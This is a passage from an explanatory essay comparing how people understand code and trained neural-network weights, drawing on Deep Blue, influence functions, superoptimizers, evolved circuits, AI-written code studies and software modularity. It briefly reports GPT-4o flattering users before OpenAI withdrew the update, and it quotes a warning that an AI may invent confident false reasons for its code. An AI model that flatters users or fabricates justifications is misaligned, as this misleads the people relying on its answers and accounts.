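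The paper also describes two occasions when the team had automated help. On one, a program repeatedly adjusted a feature's weight to see whether the weight settled on a value. If it did not, the engineers examined the feature by hand, and they altered several that turned out to be badly designed. They knew what these features were supposed to measure but had not known they were working poorly.

Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, is a harder case for the claim because its builders set its weights by a procedure that has much in common with training a neural network. In 1988, while at Carnegie Mellon University, they fitted the weights to 868 games between grandmasters. Campbell guessed starting values for roughly 100 weights, from which the machine derived nearly 40,000 hardware settings. A tuning program then adjusted the weights using least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared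 errors, so that the evaluation function would more often prefer the winner's move to the other legal moves.

The tuning also produced some of the same puzzles. Deep Thought could agree with the grandmasters more often without playing better. The team tried several formulas for correcting the weights and chose between them by trial and error. When the team let the program adjust whole tables of values, such as the bonus for a pawn on each square, the results looked strange, but Campbell recognised in them some well-known chess principles that nobody had put there. The team accumulated hundreds of sets of weights, and twelve years later the programmer who wrote the tuning code could no longer tell which set Deep Thought had used in which games.

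The Deep Thought example doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote about Deep Blue, but it shows that knowing what a number stands for is different from knowing why it has its value. Deep Thought's builders defined every feature before the fitting began, so they could say that a certain number was the bonus for a pawn on a certain square, even when the fitting had set the size of the bonus and they had no reason of their own for it. In a neural network with several layers, training determines the features too. A weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a neuron in the first, and nobody decided in advance what that neuron should respond to.

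The claim about authorship is stronger for what Deep Blue's numbers represented than for the effects of changing them. A small change to one weight could alter the scores of millions of positions in a search, and the engineers needed experiments to find out whether a change helped.

### Lost reasons and unintended behaviour

Deep Blue had a small team that stayed with it, but much other code remains in use after the people who wrote it have stopped working on it. Programmers also often copy lines that work without knowing why they work. A famous example is a short function in the 1999 computer game Quake III Arena, which quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number. One line subtracts half of the number's binary code, read as an integer, from the constant 0x5f3759df. The comment beside it is an obscene expression of bafflement. The game's lead programmer, John Carmack,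 had not written the line, which programmers had been passing to one another for years.

In 2003 the mathematician Chris Lomont worked out why the constant gives such a good approximation, then found a slightly better one. Lomont could do this without knowing the original author's reasoning because the function had a clear job. Anyone with enough mathematics could work out how the line contributed to that job and whether another number would work better. People can therefore sometimes find a justification for a line even when its author's reason is lost. Researchers who study trained networks hope to do the same for parts whose job they can identify.

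(Code written by language models complicates matters further, since a line of it may never have had a human author.)

Another objection is that authors don't intend most of the behaviour that makes software dangerous, such as crashes and security holes. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move on its 44th turn that seemed to have no point. Campbell later told Nate Silver, for the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had picked one at random as a fallback. The machine would still have played that move even if every number in its evaluation function had had a known meaning.

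This objection is right about behaviour. A computer does what the programmer wrote, even if the programmer meant something else, and in that respect an unwanted answer from a chatbot is no more unintended than a crash. But the engineers could identify the rook move as a fault because they had meant the program to choose its moves by searching. They could also look for the part that had failed to do its job. Such a part doesn't always exist even in code, because two parts can each do what their programmers intended and still cause trouble together. The delivery network has no such part, because nobody decided what either of the two numbers should do.

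### What the developers of a network decide

People do choose a trained network's objective and its training data. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, and later usually to produce answers that human or automated judges score highly. For the later stages, people may write or commission much of the data. They can explain and record these choices, and others can argue against them.

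Some developers also publish a statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of a company building a product on the model, then the user's. It also sets out default behaviour for cases where nobody has given instructions, and illustrates many of its principles with examples of better and worse answers. Anthropic calls its equivalent for Claude a constitution. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer text that explains the reasons for them, and it treats this text as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave.

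Under Turner's definition, these documents are specifications as long as the companies correct the model when it departs from them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The flattery was a fault by the company's own written standard, because the Model Spec already ruled it out. The complaint in *AI Is Not Software* that generative models have no specification is therefore less true than it was. But people can disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins, so these specifications are less exact than a rule like "free on orders of £50 or more", which gives a definite answer for every order.

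Anthropic's constitution differs from an aircraft's requirements mainly in how it is used to build the system. A programmer reads a requirement and writes a line of code to meet it. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce and grade training examples, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to fit those examples along with the rest of the training data. (How reliably this changes a model's behaviour is a separate question.) If the company kept good records, an auditor could start from a sentence about honesty and find the examples produced from it. The auditor could also test whether the model behaves honestly. But the auditor could not identify weights assigned to carry out that sentence, because nobody assigned any.

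### From a behaviour back to the training data

A network's developers could, in principle, record every change to every weight. For the delivery neuron, the record would have about four million entries, each giving the old and new values of *w* and *b* and the contribution of each of the six orders. That is more detail than Git stores, but every entry would have the same message, that the change was expected to reduce the loss.

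Researchers have looked for a more useful record through data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for a given behaviour. The most direct method is to remove an example, train again and see what changes. Without the £46 order, the gap in the shop's records runs from £36 to £58, and gradient descent approaches a cut-off of £47 instead of £52. Removing the £24 order doesn't change the final cut-off, so the £46 order has far more influence on the network's decisions.

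Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model for each of its billions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in their 2017 paper *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The formula is:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

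Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights after training, *z* is a training example, and *f* is the behaviour of interest, expressed as a number, such as how probable the model makes a certain sentence. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is the list of slopes of the loss on example *z*, one for each weight. Training harder on *z* would push the weights in the opposite direction, which accounts for the minus sign.
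- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, turns the push from *z* into the distance the weights would actually move before the other examples pushed back equally hard.
- ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ is the list of slopes of *f*. Multiplying each by the movement of its weight and adding up the results gives the change in *f*.

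The answer is the rate at which *f* would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. Researchers multiply this rate by −1/*n* to estimate the effect of removing *z* from a set of *n* examples.

A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the shop wants a single number θ for its typical order, and uses the loss ½(θ − *x*)² for an order of *x* pounds. The best θ for the six past orders is their average, £52. At that value, the slope of the loss for the £80 order is 52 − 80 = −28. *H* and the slope of *f* are both 1, so the order's influence on θ is 28. Removing the order should therefore lower θ by 28/6, to £47.33. The true average of the other five orders is £46.40. With thousands of orders, the two figures would be almost the same.

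The formula works less well for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but even the delivery neuron never gets there, because its loss can always fall a little further as the weights grow. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of retraining a network, but estimate well the effect of de-emphasising an example while keeping the network close to its trained weights and existing predictions. Size is also a problem, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries.

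In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic got around the second problem with an approximation that treats parts of the network separately, which let them apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In smaller models, the most influential passages often shared words with the answer under study, while in the largest they were more likely to share its theme. A typical answer was influenced by many passages rather than a handful, whereas a line of code comes from one change.

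OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public, and uses an index prepared in advance to search trillions of tokens in a few seconds. It does no calculation with the weights. A match shows that the model could have picked up the phrase from a document, but not that the answer would have been different without that document.

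The training passages that contain a fact can differ from those that affect a model's prediction of it. In 2025 work, Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the factual predictions of a language model with eight billion weights through a training set of 160 billion tokens. Ordinary text search was better than their influence method at finding passages that contained the fact, but the influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction, many of which did not contain the fact.

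Also in 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published a much more accurate method called MAGIC. It works backwards through the actual training run to calculate how the final output depends on how much emphasis each example gets, so it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. When they left out groups of examples and trained again, the results closely matched MAGIC's predictions. Their tests included fine-tuning a language model with about two billion weights. The method needs a training run that researchers can repeat exactly, and a new backward pass for each behaviour they want to explain. This would take a huge amount of computation for the whole training of a large chatbot.

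Even a perfect version would identify only causes, while a change record can also include the reasons for a change. The £46 order moved the network's eventual cut-off by £5, but the customer who placed it had no view on where free delivery should begin.

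## Code that no human wrote

Most code has both an author and a language that gives each line an exact meaning, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes code easier to understand than weights. The shop's programmer meant something by the 50 in the delivery program, but someone who has never met the programmer can still work out what the line does, because Python defines ">" the same way for everyone. Unusual cases help to separate the two, such as programs and circuits that no human wrote and neural networks whose weights a person did write.

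### Programs found by search

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest sequence of processor instructions that does a given job. The user specifies the job by supplying an ordinary program that already does it. The superoptimizer tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that gives the same outputs.

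One task was to find the sign of a number, which is 1 if the number is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. A compiler produced nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four, none of which compares the number with zero. They use two of the processor's storage slots, d0 and d1, and a bit called the carry, which becomes 1 when an addition or subtraction carries or borrows past the leftmost digit. The number starts in d0 and its sign ends up in d1.

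| Instruction | Effect | Starting from 7 | Starting from 0 | Starting from −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | doubles d0; the carry becomes 1 if the number was negative | carry = 0 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |
| `negx.l d0` | negates d0; the carry becomes 1 unless the number was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
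| `addx.l d1,d1` | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

Nobody chose any of these instructions for a reason, and Massalin called the logic "really convoluted". But Massalin could explain afterwards what each instruction contributes, because the processor's makers had defined exactly what each one does.

The search relied on quick tests. Massalin tried −1000, 0 and 456 first, since most wrong programs fail on at least one of them, and then every number from −1024 to 1024. The computer could test 50,000 programs a second this way, compared with about 40 with a full logical comparison. A program could pass and still be wrong for some other number, so Massalin checked the results by hand, and had not yet found an incorrect one. Cox (2008), in a blog post also called *Superoptimizer*, wrote that the method works by "sheer dumb luck", but that a human can check its results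 analytically.

Such a check can cover every possible input. Another of Massalin's programs converts two-digit numbers that a computer has stored with each digit in its own four bits. If the digits are H and L, the processor reads the stored number as 16H + L, when the true value is 10H + L. The superoptimizer's program divides 16H by 8, which gives 2H, and subtracts the result three times. The number 42, for example, is stored as 66, and taking away 8 three times leaves 42. Massalin's algebra shows that this works for any two digits:

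16H + L − 3 × 2H = 10H + L

Massalin also noticed that the same pairs of instructions kept appearing wherever a program needed the sign of a number, and hoped to collect a list of such tricks for people to reuse.

The search time grows exponentially with program length, and programs of 12 instructions took several hours. Massalin found the superoptimizer most useful for improving small sections of a program that a person had laid out, which preserved "the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) later applied the idea to a widely used compiler. These programs show that people can understand a dozen instructions that no human wrote, but they are too short to show whether people could understand a million.

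### A circuit that evolved

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a chip made of small logic cells, where software can set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. The circuit was limited to a square of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and had no clock to time the tones with. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, far less than the thousandth of a second that one cycle of the slower tone lasts.

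Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the higher-scoring strings. None of the original 50 could do the task. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to do it perfectly. As in gradient descent, a score determined every change, and nobody chose any particular connection for a reason.

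To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as possible at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells, several of which had no wired path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet fixing its value badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that the cells with no path to the output affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

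The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and he needed another 100 generations to evolve a perfect circuit there.

The 1,800 bits have a defined meaning as a diagram of connected logic gates. But the diagram describes a circuit correctly only if the designer avoids certain arrangements, such as uncontrolled feedback loops, and Thompson deliberately allowed evolution to use them. Evolution produced an analogue circuit whose behaviour depended on physical details missing from the diagram.

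*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a later article, asks whether people need to understand such bizarre circuits if they work. Further tests explained why the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit affect it: they lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and fixing the cells' values changes the delays. But the tests did not explain how the circuit measures time. All activity in the circuit stops during each high half of the tone's cycle, yet its next behavior depends on how long that half lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips behaved the same way.

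Thompson's circuit is much harder to explain than Massalin's four instructions, mainly because its written description leaves out some of what it does. Its size may also contribute, but the lack of a human author can't account for the difference, since neither had one. A trained network's equations don't have this kind of omission, because the network runs as ordinary arithmetic on digital chips and a neuron can affect the output only through the connections in those equations.

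### Code written by language models

AI-written code is a better test of whether people can do without an author in large systems. Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* Google DeepMind gave a similar picture in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

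These figures are compatible because a person can direct a change without typing any of it. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues about submitting more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any of it. Such an engineer can probably explain the purpose of each change, but not necessarily why a particular line is written as it is. The model's code may still look as though a person chose every line deliberately, because the model learned from human code and uses the same kinds of names and layouts.

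Another interviewee compared distrust of AI-written code to the early distrust of compilers. Programmers used to check the machine code in compilers' output, and most eventually stopped. The comparison is fair in that nobody chooses each instruction in that output either. But a compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, whereas a request in English often has several meanings. If the shop's owner asks for "free delivery over £50", a model may write ">" or ">=", and possibly nobody deliberately chose between them.

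### Do developers understand AI-written code?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third task. The experimenter then planted bugs in the participant's two programs and in a ready-made program for the third task, for instance by reversing a condition or adding 1 to a number. The participants, who had not known about this step in advance, had to find the bugs by reading the code.

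| | Code written alone | Code written with the chatbot | Code not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found bugs that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants who used the chatbot spent about ten minutes less writing code and half a minute more searching for bugs, but they missed more bugs. The more of the chatbot's code they copied, and the more of the task description they pasted into their prompts, the longer they took to find each bug.

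Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the advantage of writing code alone may have come from memory rather than understanding. The experiment is also better evidence about the effect of having written code oneself than about the effect of human authorship. One participant found the unfamiliar program easier to follow than the chatbot's code and thought this was because people's code is usually clearer, but a language model had written the unfamiliar program too. People who had never seen a program still found about two thirds of its bugs in roughly four minutes, using only the code, a description of the task and an example. But each program was a single short method, and a large system would be much harder.

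Other experiments reviewed by Oertel and colleagues had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which can do much more of the work itself. The students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their own code was for. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding between those with and without AI, although participants who let the AI take the lead struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned. Qiao and colleagues studied 15 people and found that those who checked the AI's work often understood more. How developers use AI seems to matter a lot.

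### Comprehension, cognitive and intent debt

Problems that are minor in a single method may grow in a system that a team maintains for years. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt. Developers knowingly accept working code before they can explain it or change it safely, and put off understanding it.

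Not understanding generated code becomes a problem when someone has to change it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who pasted whole layout files into ChatGPT, said what arrangement they wanted and used the file it returned. The feature worked, but they got stuck when they needed to modify it.

Some developers in Lyu and colleagues' study handed maintenance back to AI and relied on regression tests to catch mistakes. About 54 per cent of survey respondents rated this as effective, while 67 per cent favoured keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code when necessary. That would make the code disposable, but somebody would still have to know its purpose.

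The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes these two problems in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. In a course Storey taught, one student team got stuck in the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students first blamed messy code, but then found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. They had lost what Naur called the theory of the program, even though the program was new and everyone who had made it was still on the team.

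Storey thinks teams should record their intentions when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for this. People use it to build guided paths through a system, linking users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests. AI can suggest stops along a path and flag outdated ones, but people decide what matters.

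Practitioners describe much the same problems. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. One wrote of AI-written systems that "the codebase persists. The justification does not", and another warned that an AI may invent a confident reason for its code when it has none. The review doesn't estimate how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues also say that the problem is older than AI, which mainly increases its speed and scale.

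### Weights written by people

The reverse case is a neural network whose weights come from a program that a person wrote. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made a compiler that produces transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with layers called MLPs, which work on each position separately. Tracr takes programs in a small language called RASP, whose operations roughly match these two kinds of layer. One example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

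```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr gives each variable its own place in the list of activations that passes from layer to layer. In this network, the list has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds the answer. Tracr then sets the weights so that an MLP layer calculates *is_x* and an attention layer takes the average. Someone could find out what a weight is for by tracing it back to a line of the program, much as an aircraft inspector traces code to a requirement. So the fact that weights are numbers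 does not by itself make them incomprehensible.

Networks like this are wasteful, because every variable has its own place even when the network rarely needs it. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the list of activations into a shorter one. They left the original weights alone and trained only the table of numbers that converts between the two lists, penalising the network whenever a layer's output differed from the original. In the letter-counting network, the list could shrink from 14 numbers to six with almost no loss of accuracy.

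A second network, which sorted numbers, remained almost perfectly accurate after compression but no longer worked exactly as its program specified. The program recorded where each number should go as a row of on-off values, one for each position. The compressed network seemed to use a single number instead. The original program would therefore have been an incorrect explanation of this step in the compressed network, even though Lindner and colleagues had tried to make training preserve the step.

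Tracr's developers don't expect anyone to use it to compile a full language model, because somebody would first have to write a program that does what the model does. The networks Tracr produces are mainly useful for testing interpretability tools, since researchers can compare a tool's explanation with the program the network came from.

### What an author adds to a defined language

If a language model had written the faulty ">" in the shop's delivery program, anyone who knows Python could still work out what the program charges for an order of exactly £50. But only the owner, who may never have seen the line, could say whether that charge was a mistake. The superoptimizer also needed human intentions only to establish what a program should do. The user's original program defined the right answers, so a new program could be checked against them even though nobody had chosen its instructions.

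An author's intentions about individual lines matter most where the specification leaves a choice open, such as whether "order_total" in a shop's code includes discounts. People can work out from the rest of the code how the program treats discounts, but they may not be able to find out why. If a model made the choice to fill a gap in a request, perhaps nobody ever had a reason, and the shop would then have to decide what it wants.

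A defined language lets people work out what code does without its author's help, but this can't be the whole difference between code and weights, because a network's arithmetic is just as well defined as the instructions in Massalin's programs. Massalin could explain a program of four instructions because it was so short. Probably no one could have explained one with millions of instructions in no particular order. Large programs are easier to follow when they have meaningful names and separate parts for separate jobs, and language models can learn to write this way from human code. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't require a network to keep its jobs separate, and in the sorting network it changed a layout that the compiler had made easy to read.

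## Modules in software

A programmer who writes the shop's checkout page can use the delivery program without reading it. The programmer only needs to know that it takes an order total and returns a fee in pounds. If someone later corrects the ">" or rewrites all five lines, the code for the checkout page can stay as it is.

Dividing a large program into modules limits how much anyone has to keep in mind at once. To understand a module of 500 lines that uses ten others, a programmer reads those 500 lines and ten short descriptions instead of the whole system. This only works if the boundaries are in the right places. If a program were cut into pieces at random, a programmer would have to read most of them to understand any one.

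### Two ways to divide one program

Programmers were already praising modules in the early 1970s, usually without saying how to choose them. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, such as titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, turning "red wool socks" into "wool socks red" and then "socks red wool". It then prints all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

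The flowchart design has a module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) and another that runs them in order. The modules work on shared tables in the computer's memory. For example, the input module packs the characters into memory four at a time, and the shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line starts. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program this way.

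Parnas started the information-hiding design from a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and gave each one a module to hide it from the other modules. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules can access it only by calling the module's functions. For example, CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r. No code outside line storage depends on how the characters are arranged in memory. The shifting module has a similar function for the shifted lines, so other modules don't depend on whether those lines are stored in full or computed on request.

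Parnas then went through five likely changes and asked which modules a programmer would have to edit:

| Change | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the text in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Stop packing characters four at a time | Every module | Line storage |
| Store the shifted lines in full | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Shifting |
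| Sort gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

Both designs divide the work into small programs with defined interfaces, so having interfaces is not enough. In the flowchart design, the interfaces are the table formats, and a programmer can't change a format without changing all the code that uses it. The formats also make the program harder to understand, because some details of the tables that the output module reads make sense only to someone who knows how the other modules work.

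Parnas called this last point a "subjective judgment", and a good programmer could have written the whole index program in a week or two. The comparison therefore explains why hiding decisions should help, but doesn't show how much it helps in large systems. The benefit also depends on guessing correctly what will change. If the shop starts charging for delivery by weight, every piece of code that calls the delivery calculation will have to supply a weight as well as a total. Parnas admitted to a mistake of this kind in the information-hiding design. Its description of the shifting module specified an order for the lines that other modules didn't need, which ruled out some simpler ways of writing the program.

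Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce the same program once a computer had assembled them into runnable form. The modules exist in the source code and its documentation, which people use to understand and change the program, but the computer does not need them to run it. The developers of a trained network usually have only the runnable version.

### Weak links between parts

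Ten years earlier, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had described a similar property in organisms, companies and molecules. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows at a rate of 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, but only 1 or 2 between neighbouring cubicles in different rooms. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear.

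In a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time. Over a long time, it depends on them only in aggregate, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later changes. An interface in a program should act like the wall of a room. What happens inside a module may be complicated, but little of it should affect the code outside.

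Simon argued that such systems can arise without a designer. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, assemble watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at each interruption, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the group he is working on. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster when they can be built from stable pieces, which would explain why so much of nature is made of such pieces.

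Modules can therefore arise without an author. But Simon's parable is about processes that add parts one by one and can lose unfinished work. Gradient descent starts with a complete network and adjusts all its weights together, so his argument alone is not a reason to expect modules in a trained network.

### Working out the whole from the parts

Weak links between modules help people understand a program because they make compositionality possible, which means people can work out what the whole does from its parts. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who thinks neural networks lack this property, explains that it lets engineers build and check parts separately and reuse them without looking inside them.

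Suppose the shop gives members 10 per cent off and then calculates delivery:

```
total = apply_discount(basket_total)
fee = delivery_fee(total)
```

Someone who knows what the two functions do can work out the delivery charge for a member with a £54 basket without reading the code of either. The discount brings the total to £48.60, which is below £50, so delivery costs £4.

This reasoning would fail if "apply_discount" also did something its description left out, such as lowering the free-delivery threshold to £45. The member would then get free delivery, and nobody could tell why from the two lines above or from the code of "delivery_fee". Because of that one undisclosed effect, a programmer would have to read the code of both functions.

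### Measuring dependencies

Researchers can estimate how far a program is from this ideal by recording which files depend on which others in a table called a design structure matrix, which has a row and a column for every file. File A depends on file B if changing B might force a change in A, for instance because A calls one of B's functions.

Suppose a program has four files. A depends on B, B depends on C, and D stands alone. Each row of this table shows what one file depends on:

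| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | itself | directly | indirectly | – |
| **B** | – | itself | directly | – |
| **C** | – | – | itself | – |
| **D** | – | – | – | itself |

If module A depends on module B, and B depends on module C, then A depends on C indirectly, because a change in C might force a change in B, which might force one in A. For larger programs, a computer can find such chains by representing the direct dependencies as a matrix of ones and zeros. Multiplying the matrix by itself shows which modules are connected by chains of two links, multiplying the result by the original matrix shows which are connected by chains of three, and so on.

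Propagation cost is the share of all ordered pairs of files, each file paired with itself included, in which the first depends directly or indirectly on the second:

propagation cost = pairs with a dependency / *N*²

Here *N* is the number of files. The table has 16 cells and seven dependencies, so the propagation cost is 7/16, or 44 per cent. On average, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 44 per cent of the program, counting the changed file.

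Now suppose a programmer makes C depend on A. This one link creates three new dependencies, because C now depends on A and B, and B now depends on A. The propagation cost rises to 10/16, or 63 per cent. A, B and C now form a cycle, so a change to any of them could affect the other two.

### Linux and Mozilla

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin used these methods in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* to compare Linux, which volunteers and companies develop in the open, with Mozilla, a web browser that began as a commercial product of Netscape. They also compared Mozilla's code before and after a 1998 redesign meant to make it more modular and easier for outside contributors to work on.

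*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013), a later study of 1,286 releases of 17 systems, measured the largest cycle of files in each release and called it the Core. Every file in the Core depends on every other, at least indirectly.

| Release | Files in the system | Files in the Core | Core as a share of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, April 1998 | about 1,700 | 561 | 33% |
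| Mozilla, December 1998, after the redesign | 1,508 | 223 | 15% |
| Mozilla, last release studied | 5,899 | 157 | 2.7% |
| Linux 2.3.39 | 2,419 | 118 | 4.9% |
| Linux, last release studied | 8,414 | 621 | 7.4% |

These results also give a minimum for Mozilla's propagation cost. In April 1998, 60 per cent of the files belonged to the Core or depended on it. Each of these files therefore depended on all the Core files and on everything the Core files used, which together made up 46 per cent of the system. These dependencies alone account for 60% × 46%, or about 28 per cent, of all pairs of files. After the redesign, the same calculation gives 61% × 18%, or about 11 per cent.

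Programmers can't easily see a Core from how they have arranged the files. In Linux 2.3.39, eight of the ten top-level folders contained Core files. Baldwin and colleagues found that neither the number of files nor the average number of direct dependencies reliably showed whether a system had a large Core.

The type of organisation seems to matter, though the evidence comes from only five pairs of programs, too few to settle the question. The programs in each pair were similar in size and purpose, and the one that began as open source always had the smaller Core. In the financial software pair, the Core made up 3.4 per cent of the open-source program and nearly 70 per cent of the other. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that programmers who work in the same building can cope with tangled code by talking to each other, while scattered volunteers need parts they can work on separately.

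The Core's share varied widely among small systems, reaching up to 75 per cent, but in systems of more than 3,000 files it never exceeded 20 per cent, except in the operating system Open Solaris. Large programs can therefore stay fairly modular. However, the sample was not random and included only systems that had attracted many users. Projects that became too tangled to maintain may never have grown large enough to be included.

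Propagation cost is also only a rough measure of modularity, because it counts all links equally, whether they go through a narrow interface or depend on many internal details. Parnas's index program shows how this can mislead. If each module is one file and only function calls count as dependencies, the flowchart design has a propagation cost of 9/25, or 36 per cent, because its only calls are from the controlling module to the other four. The information-hiding design has a propagation cost of about 50 per cent, because its modules call one another much more, although changes to it spread less. Counting only calls leaves out the shared tables, which cause most of the problems in the flowchart design.

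### Shared variables in Toyota's engine software

Shared data was central to a court case about a fatal crash in 2007 involving a 2005 Toyota Camry. At the trial in Oklahoma in October 2013, Toyota blamed the driver and the plaintiffs blamed the throttle-control software. Philip Koopman and Michael Barr were the plaintiffs' software experts, and Koopman (2014) recounts the trial in a set of slides.

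Much of their criticism concerned global variables, stored values that any part of a program can read or change. If 20 functions use a global variable and its value is wrong, any of the 20 might be responsible. Barr's slides for the testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, cite NASA's finding that the Camry's software had more than 11,000 global variables. Koopman told the court that a handful might be acceptable, but "10,000, no, we're done", according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

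The number of global variables alone proves less than Koopman implied. *why every embedded software developer* (2017), a critique of the testimony, points out that Koopman had not seen the source code and that the program had about a million lines, or roughly a hundred for each global variable. It argues that people could use criticisms like these to disparage anyone's code. The total also doesn't show how many parts of the program used each variable, which matters because a thousand variables each used by a single function would do less harm than one that fifty functions change.

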